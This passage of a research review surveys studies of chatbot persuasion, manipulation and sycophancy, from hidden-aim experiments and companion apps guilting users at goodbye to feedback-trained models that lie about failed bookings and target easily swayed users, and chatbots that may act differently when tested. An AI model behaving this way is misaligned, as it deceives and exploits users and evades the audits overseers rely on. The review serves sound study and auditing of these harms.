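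If she believes any of the six false claims, though, the chatbot has deceived her, whether or not anyone intended it. She is unlikely to notice. In the 2026 experiments, whether participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

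The number of claims can be a problem even when they are all true. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether this happened in their experiments, because each claim might also add a little persuasion, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person. They do have some evidence against this explanation, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the chatbots' effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

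A conversation is therefore not manipulative just because it contains many claims. A barrister also presents one side at length, but the jury knows that and hears the other side. The case for calling it manipulation is much stronger when someone selects replies purely by how far they shift opinion. The software used in 2025 to choose among draft replies did this, and it slightly reduced accuracy. It meets Klenk's criterion of indifference because it picked arguments for their effect and not to show the user good reasons. A company that knew a third of its chatbot's claims were false, and kept using it because it persuaded people, would be manipulating its users by almost any definition.

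### Agents with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation directly in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. In one scenario, participants chose among four fitness trackers. The best one suited the buyer's needs and budget. Another was available only by pre-order and might not exist, a third was too expensive, and the last had a low price but a costly subscription.

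Participants rated the four options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten exchanges, and rated them again. One version gave neutral help. Another had a secret instruction to steer participants towards a particular bad option, with 100 points for success, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. A third version had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

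In the purchase scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61 per cent of cases when the chatbot had the secret aim, 60 per cent when it also had the tactics, and 28 per cent when it was neutral. (The article's abstract gives 36 per cent for the neutral version.) For emotional problems, the figures were 42, 42 and 13 per cent. Most participants rated even the manipulative versions as helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent of participants mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot had only the secret aim, and 29 per cent did when it also had the tactics.

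Participants in this experiment lost no money, and the products had no brand names or outside reviews. All three versions of the chatbot also had the participant's personality scores. The most important limit is that the experiment compared biased advice with neutral advice, which shows that biased advice can lead people to worse choices but not how much secrecy contributed. Measuring that would require another chatbot that pushed the same products but openly admitted it was selling them.

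### False memories of a robbery

Chatbots can also change what people think they saw. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some participants then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot.

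Some participants answered the questions on a form, some answered a chatbot that only read the questions out, and some answered a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each answer. The researchers had told this last chatbot to agree with the participant. If someone said yes to the question about the car, it confirmed the answer, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

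| Condition | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot that only asked | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The chatbot that only asked questions did not produce significantly more false memories than the form, so the extra harm seems to come from the other chatbot's agreement and elaboration rather than the chat format. A week later, users of that other chatbot still had their false memories, but the gap between them and the control group had narrowed because the control group had developed more false memories.

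The researchers supplied both the misleading questions and the instruction to agree, so the experiment can't show how often a chatbot would do this unprompted. A human interviewer who agreed and elaborated in the same way might have done as much damage. But an ordinary chatbot that tends to flatter users could reinforce a mistake the user brought to the conversation, without anyone planning it.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulative tactics

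*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim also needs manipulative tactics to influence people. Researchers at Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They gave two versions of Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering savings into a risky fund. They told one version to use tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. The other had only the goal and a rule against deceiving people or making things up. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

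The table shows the share of people who started on the opposite side and switched. The percentages follow from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Subject | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The tactics made a significant difference to switching only in the health conversations. Yet in the policy conversations, another language model found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it was not. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. The share of manipulative replies is therefore a poor predictor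 of how many people's opinions a chatbot will change.

The counts are uncertain because the model that produced them was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples but matched human raters on only 57 per cent of a set of difficult ones. The comparison with cards also doesn't establish how much of the effect came from conversation itself, since discussing two unfamiliar funds may simply have helped people understand them better.

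The researchers also measured behaviour. In the investment task, 62 per cent of people whose chatbot used the tactics staked bonus money on their chosen strategy, compared with 60 per cent of those whose chatbot had only the covert goal and 52 per cent of those who read cards. But the chatbots did not significantly increase donations to a political cause or spending on supplements. Results also differed between countries, most notably in India, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

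### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich tested chatbots on people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had not agreed to take part in research. The test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, ask others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The team used its accounts to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models without the forum's users knowing.

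For some comments, a second model guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the first could tailor its argument. The accounts also used invented personal histories, with one claiming to be a man who had survived statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In its instructions, the team falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

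The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the team told them about it. They objected that their members had never agreed to be subjects, and that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally. The team replied that a person had checked every comment before posting it, and that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

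Google DeepMind's researchers also misled their participants by inventing charities and investment funds, but those participants had signed up for a study and learned the truth straight afterwards. The Reddit users trusted people who didn't exist, in a forum for discussing sincere opinions, sometimes about painful subjects.

In a draft, the team reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. This would be the most realistic evidence available, because the users were unpaid and chose the topics themselves. But the team didn't randomly assign users to human or AI replies, and the human comments came from many people who put in varying amounts of effort. The AI accounts could also claim any experience that suited the argument, which an honest person can't do. Without a published article, outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

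### From a paid session to ordinary life

In most persuasion experiments, the participants are online workers paid to talk with a chatbot for ten minutes or more. Few people would choose to spend that long debating housing policy with one. The effect on a whole electorate depends on how many people have such conversations and how much of the change lasts. If one voter in twenty had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, the average opinion in the electorate would move by about 0.6 points on the day and about 0.1 points ten months later. That could still matter in a very close vote.

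People may also report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. The follow-up makes this less likely to be the full explanation, since few people would keep up the pretence for ten months, but it could explain some of the immediate shift. The donations are better evidence because they cost participants something, and they show effects beyond ratings on a scale.

Some features of the experiments probably make chatbots seem less persuasive than they would be in practice. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas someone who asks an assistant which fitness tracker to buy has no reason to expect a sales pitch. A person may also talk to the same chatbot every day for a year, and single-session experiments can't show whether the effects of repeated persuasion would add up or level off.

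The human competitors in these experiments were strangers who had to type. Neither they nor the chatbots had the kind of relationship with participants that a friend or doctor has when giving advice. Participants also usually heard only one side. In an election campaign, voters would hear from the other candidate, and perhaps from that candidate's chatbot, so two equally persuasive programs might largely cancel each other out. The effects would not cancel out if only one campaign could afford a good chatbot, or if the company behind the best model decided which side it would argue for.

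## Audits of what deployed chatbots do to users

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots to persuade people. The results show what chatbots can do, but not how the products people use behave without that instruction. Researchers audit those products to find out.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the window. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found farewells in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot and in about 12 per cent of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app. The longer people had been chatting, the more likely they were to say goodbye. The software can therefore use a farewell as a sign that an engaged user is about to leave, and most companion apps make more money the longer people stay.

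The researchers then tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user and made small talk for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers read the apps' responses and sorted any manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
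| Guilt | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 16% |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user by the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.ai in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish never did. De Freitas and his colleagues report an average of 37.4 per cent, which excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31 per cent.

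De Freitas and colleagues call these "real farewells" in their abstract, although no person was trying to leave. The apps' replies were real, and they came after only four exchanges, so they don't depend on a long relationship. It is less clear who is responsible for them. On Character.ai, for example, users create the characters, so a character who grabs people by the arm may do so because a user wrote him as a possessive boyfriend. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from the developers' instructions, from training or from neither. Flourish shows that a company can avoid them. Using a goodbye to prolong a chat is older than these apps, as XiaoIce's bedtime conversation about a singer shows.

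To see whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or with one of five tactics. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Guilt | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
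| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The article's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in messages, sounds dramatic because people who got a plain farewell sent almost none. In absolute terms, the most effective reply, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say, kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer.

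According to the questionnaires they filled in afterwards, participants stayed in the chat out of curiosity. The other tactics worked more through anger, which led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, perhaps because they typed a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. These explanations are less certain than the effect, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the emotions.

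Of 250 participants who wrote back, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite. One told a chatbot that had begged for company, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Another offered to come back after eight that evening when a chatbot called Jessie described grabbing them by the arm.

In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated the app. They considered all five tactics more manipulative than a plain farewell. Guilt and restraint also made them much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the "one more thing" reply did not. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints to identify the tactic that holds people longest, and they have little commercial reason to drop it.

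### Pressure outside the conversation

An app can also steer people with the design of its screens. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. For each app, one researcher followed a script that covered signing up, exploring the free version, buying a subscription and cancelling it. Two researchers then separately reviewed the recordings of the later stages and marked the dark patterns, whether or not the designers had intended them.

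The researchers found 87 cases in which an app gave misleading information or hid or delayed something the user needed to know. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opened a chat, and suggested similar characters whenever the user closed one. Linky had slot-machine games and sent unprompted messages that appeared to come from other people. The count depends on how thoroughly the researchers explored each app, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would run into these features.

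*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) uses the term "relationship-based" deceptive patterns for designs that exploit people's wish for a relationship. Participants described limits on how much they could talk to their companions, and the study treats these limits as one way to make money from their attachment. People with ordinary subscriptions also pay for continued access, but they don't usually think the service will miss them.

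### DarkBench

General assistants such as ChatGPT don't usually beg users to stay, so auditors have looked for less obvious behaviour. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts for *DarkBench*, with help from language models, to bring out six kinds of dark pattern. They gave the prompts to 14 models from five companies and used three of those models to grade all the replies.

| Category | What the graders looked for | Average rate | Range across models |
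|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially a misleading one | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice and the like | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
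| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

Averaged over all categories, 48 per cent of replies contained a dark pattern, with rates ranging from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues designed every prompt to provoke a dark pattern, so these figures don't measure how often one appears in ordinary replies. Some categories also have less to do with manipulation than others. For example, a model that helps a user write misinformation may harm other people, but it isn't manipulating the user.

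The comparison between models is more useful, since they were all given the same prompts. Models from the same company tended to score alike, which suggests that a developer's choices affect the results. But the scores also depend on the graders. Gemini, for instance, rated replies from Gemini models as less biased toward brands than the other two graders did. The researchers also tested the models without the hidden instructions that companies add to their products, so a chatbot built on one of these models might do better or worse.

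### How often models take the user's side

DarkBench found sycophancy in only 13 per cent of replies, but it counted only dishonest agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy more broadly, as whether a model endorses what the user has done or plans to do. A reply can do this while disagreeing with the user's words, such as when a user types "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers that she did what was right for her.

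The team tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and concluded that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39 per cent of the replies that took a clear position. The article puts the models' rate 48 per cent higher and labels that figure a difference from the human rate, so it appears to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action, which left only 885 of the 3,027 replies for a typical model.

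The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In all 2,000 cases, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models' answers sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

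The human rate here is zero only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict, and Reddit users can be wrong about manners. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid volunteers' judgements instead. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

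Cheng's team then tested the effect of such replies on 2,405 people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

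People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated the quality of its answers 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, participants read about an imaginary dispute and an answer to it, then wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who read a flattering answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who read a critical one.

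Participants who believed that a person had written the answer trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but it influenced both groups equally. So an AI label that makes a sympathetic message less comforting, as in Rubin's experiments, may do nothing to protect people from an AI's advice.

The study had no neutral chatbot and no group that went without a chatbot. It compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so some of the gap may be due to the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, and a person who has done nothing wrong may be right not to apologise.

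In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided immediately, without a chatbot, while others discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned opposite ways on a decision closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. It did so even though it was sycophantic, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers whom they asked for a prediction, 82 per cent had expected the two camps to move apart, as they should if flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per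 cent of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the camps ended up about as far apart as they did without any chatbot.

The most likely explanation is that even one-sided advice contains information. When a question had a correct answer, people who discussed it got closer to that answer, and they may have taken some flattery into account. Sycophancy still did harm in this experiment because it removed the benefit that more balanced advice would have brought.

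The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can give someone useful facts about an investment, but its only information about a quarrel is what one side has typed, so it has less basis for challenging that person's view. Participants' preferences also depended on which chatbots were compared, and users seem to want some agreement but not as much as possible. Cheng's participants preferred a flattering chatbot to a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked the extra-sycophantic version slightly less than the ordinary one.

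### How training on approval can produce manipulation

A developer can train a model to manipulate people without wanting to, if the training rewards whatever they approve of. Suppose a chatbot's users can mark each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down:

1. A user says she is thinking of quitting her job to sell candles, and the chatbot gives one of several possible replies.
2. Over many such conversations, replies that praise the plan get slightly more thumbs-up than replies that ask about her savings.
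3. Training makes the praise more likely and the question less likely.
4. The developer releases the new version and collects more thumbs, which push it further the same way.

No one checks whether the candle business was a good idea. The user may find out a year after she gave her thumbs-up.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on feedback from other language models playing users. In one setting, users wanted help booking a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage them if they rewarded encouragement.

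Because most people would presumably not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, the team made only a small share of the simulated users easy to sway. Even when that share was 2 per cent, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A calculation with invented approval rates shows why training favours this. Average approval is 0.98 times the rate among most users plus 0.02 times the rate among the easily swayed:

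| What the model does | Approval from most users | Approval from easily swayed users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the easily swayed | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The third approach scores highest, so training will tend towards it if the model can tell the two groups apart. It barely raises the average score, but the people it harms are those least able to resist it.

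Williams and colleagues only partly prevented this. Mixing in ordinary safety training helped little. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about reservations but began to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Carroll's test of intent is whether a system finds another way to the same end. But the booking assistant changed through a new course of training, which selected a different successful reply, so the result doesn't show that the model planned anything. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though it may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Klenk's criterion is easier to apply, because the training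 selected replies for the approval they brought and not for the reasons they gave people.

The experiment used only simulated users, who may have been easier to please than real people. It still reveals a weakness in audits, because standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish the model that targeted 2 per cent of users from the original. An auditor who sends every chatbot the same questions, without the signs of dependence that trigger the harmful replies, could easily pass such a model.

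### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI made a similar mistake with real users when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

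According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training already scored replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and the update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

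OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the model's sycophancy. None of the tests required for a release measured it. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong. Those users' approval was poor evidence against sycophancy, since people are likely to enjoy using a model that flatters them.

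Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour plainly contradicted the company's published rules, which include a section against sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing models, to give more weight to its testers' impressions, and to withhold models that behave badly, even if users like them.

### Is approval the main cause?

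Evidence from models whose developers publish every stage of training suggests that much sycophancy starts before training on user ratings, the cause that the GPT-4o update seems to point to. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models after each stage. They measured whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, echoed the user's opinions, or spared the user's feelings when giving advice.

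The models were already sycophantic after learning from example conversations, before any training on people's preferences. Their sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, the example conversations made the largest difference. They raised the score of one model, OLMo 3, from 53 to 84 per cent, and preference training then raised it only to 88.

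Yang and colleagues conclude that developers, who choose the examples, bear more of the responsibility than users do. That seems fair for the models they tested, but those models learned from fixed sets of preferences, not from repeated rounds of approval by their own users. OpenAI's account and the experiments by Williams's team concern feedback from users, which can add to any sycophancy a model already has. Approval may also have shaped the examples, since developers often use replies from existing models, some of which had learned to please people.

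### Measuring newer models

Every model in the DarkBench results is now at least two years old, and Cheng's team finished testing models in August 2025. More recently, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which powered leading chatbots in September 2026. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy had not changed significantly since 2024, so by this measure models in general have not become more balanced, despite the attention that followed the GPT-4o update.

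The measure covers only how one-sided a model's arguments are in its first reply. A company could have made its chatbot less gushing, or less likely to encourage a delusion, without changing that figure much. The grader also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 counted the arguments until its developer retired it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models added after April 2026. If the newer grader is stricter or more lenient, the switch could hide a small trend or create one.

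Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Conlon and Schwardmann checked whether this could explain their experimental results and concluded that it could not. The risk is probably greater for audits that give a model an obvious opportunity to manipulate the user, such as DarkBench, or that use another model to play the user. A chatbot that asks lonely customers to stay when they say goodbye might not do so when it detects a test.

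## Surveys, usage records and long trials

Audits record only a chatbot's replies, so researchers use surveys, company logs and a few longer trials to study what happens to people who talk to one regularly over a long period. These sources show that many people confide in chatbots and that those who do so most tend to be lonelier, but they provide much less evidence about why.

### How many people use chatbots for company

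Estimates of how many young people use AI for company range from 12 to 72 per cent. The highest comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. The organisation surveyed children again for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). The lowest estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), for which McClain, Anderson and colleagues asked about particular uses. The largest of the four surveys is Gallup's, reported by Gault (2026) in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

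| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | US teenagers | Ever using an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | 1,458 US teenagers | Casual conversation with a chatbot | 16% |
| Pew, autumn 2025 | The same | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
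| Gallup, summer 2026 | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |

The first two surveys took place within a few months of each other, so most of the gap between their results probably comes from differences in their questions. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that the survey behind the 72 per cent figure defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". According to Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the examples included Character.AI and Replika, but also ChatGPT or Claude if someone used them as companions. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

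Gallup's survey with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital covered 15,925 young people, who answered online between 28 May and 21 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*. AI companions don't seem to be their only friends, since 93 per cent reported at least one strong friendship in person. Most users also don't think especially highly of their AI companions. Almost half of the Australians with one rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12 per cent of the Poles did, and the most common rating in most countries was medium.

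Common Sense Media's October 2026 survey covered 1,211 American children aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of 9-year-olds and 73 per cent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Because the survey counted chatbots and companions together, it shows how early children start using them but not how many are looking for a friend. Few seem enthralled, as only 11 per cent of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4 per cent of the children named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without.

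Some young people find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a professional. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* covers a 2026 survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland. About half found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37 per cent for a psychologist. More found it easy to talk to friends (68 per cent) or parents (61 per cent).

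Apps built for companionship account for only part of this use. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) estimates that English-language companion apps have 68 million monthly users worldwide. General assistants have more than a billion users, and if one in ten sometimes wanted company from an assistant, that group would outnumber companion-app users.

### What OpenAI found in ChatGPT's logs

People may not remember how they use a chatbot, or may not want to say. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, therefore compared what users said with what they did. The team, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, analysed more than three million conversations without anyone reading them:

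1. A language model checked each conversation for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot.
2. If it found one, it ran narrower checks linked to that theme, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name like "honey".
3. The researchers then worked out how often each check came up positive in each user's conversations.

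Researchers compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Emotional cues were more common among the power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues. Most people in the sample used ChatGPT for tasks or in a fairly neutral way.

Among the 4,076 people who answered a short questionnaire, power users were only slightly more likely than the others to call ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. The questionnaire appeared on the ChatGPT website, but the voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed many of the people who mainly talked to ChatGPT aloud.

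An average over all users can easily hide such a small group. Suppose 99 out of 100 users have one emotional conversation a month and the other user has 100. The average is about two, though no user has two conversations a month.

### Small rates and large numbers

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. In a given week, it said, about 0.15 per cent of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure means

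0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The third comes to about 560,000. These numbers show how often the chatbot's reply could matter. If it handled 99 per cent of the first group well, it would still fail 12,000 people a week. The numbers don't show that ChatGPT caused the crises, because among 800 million people many will always be thinking of suicide, and some of them will tell whatever program they are using.

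Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users are in danger, and that a detector finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag 0.135 per cent of users correctly and almost 0.1 per cent by mistake. The published rate would then be about 0.23 per cent, more than 50 per cent above the true rate. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

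In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations, looking for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In the most serious cases Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, passed firm moral judgement on a partner it had never heard from, or wrote an entire personal message that the user apparently sent unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, much as Cheng's participants preferred the flattering chatbot.

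Anthropic's rate is per conversation and OpenAI's is per user, so the two can't be compared directly. If every conversation had an independent one in a thousand chance of a severe problem, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). The real figure for a typical user is probably much lower, because such conversations are likely to cluster among a few people, as the emotional ones do in Phang's data, and those people would face a correspondingly higher risk. Anthropic's researchers also measured only the potential for distortion, and a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards, such as leaving a partner.

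### Loneliness in the surveys

Gallup found that people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than others. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern among children in March 2026. Of those who used AI every day, 54 per cent felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never.

That second result is weaker evidence about companionship than it seems, because Common Sense Media told the children that "AI" included search-engine summaries, image generators and writing assistants. A child could use these daily without confiding in any of them. The report also compares AI users by how often they felt lonely. Among those who often or sometimes did, 45 per cent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely.

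The JED Foundation, an American mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 schoolchildren. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that students who used AI when they were in emotional distress had worse mental health and were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Because all of these students had been in distress, some of the link would appear even if chatbots had no effect, unless the analysis compared them with equally distressed students who had turned elsewhere.

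Chatbots that make people lonely and lonely people who choose chatbots can produce exactly the same survey. Suppose that 1,000 students answer a questionnaire in June:

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 who use a companion chatbot | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| 700 who don't | 210 | 490 | 30% |

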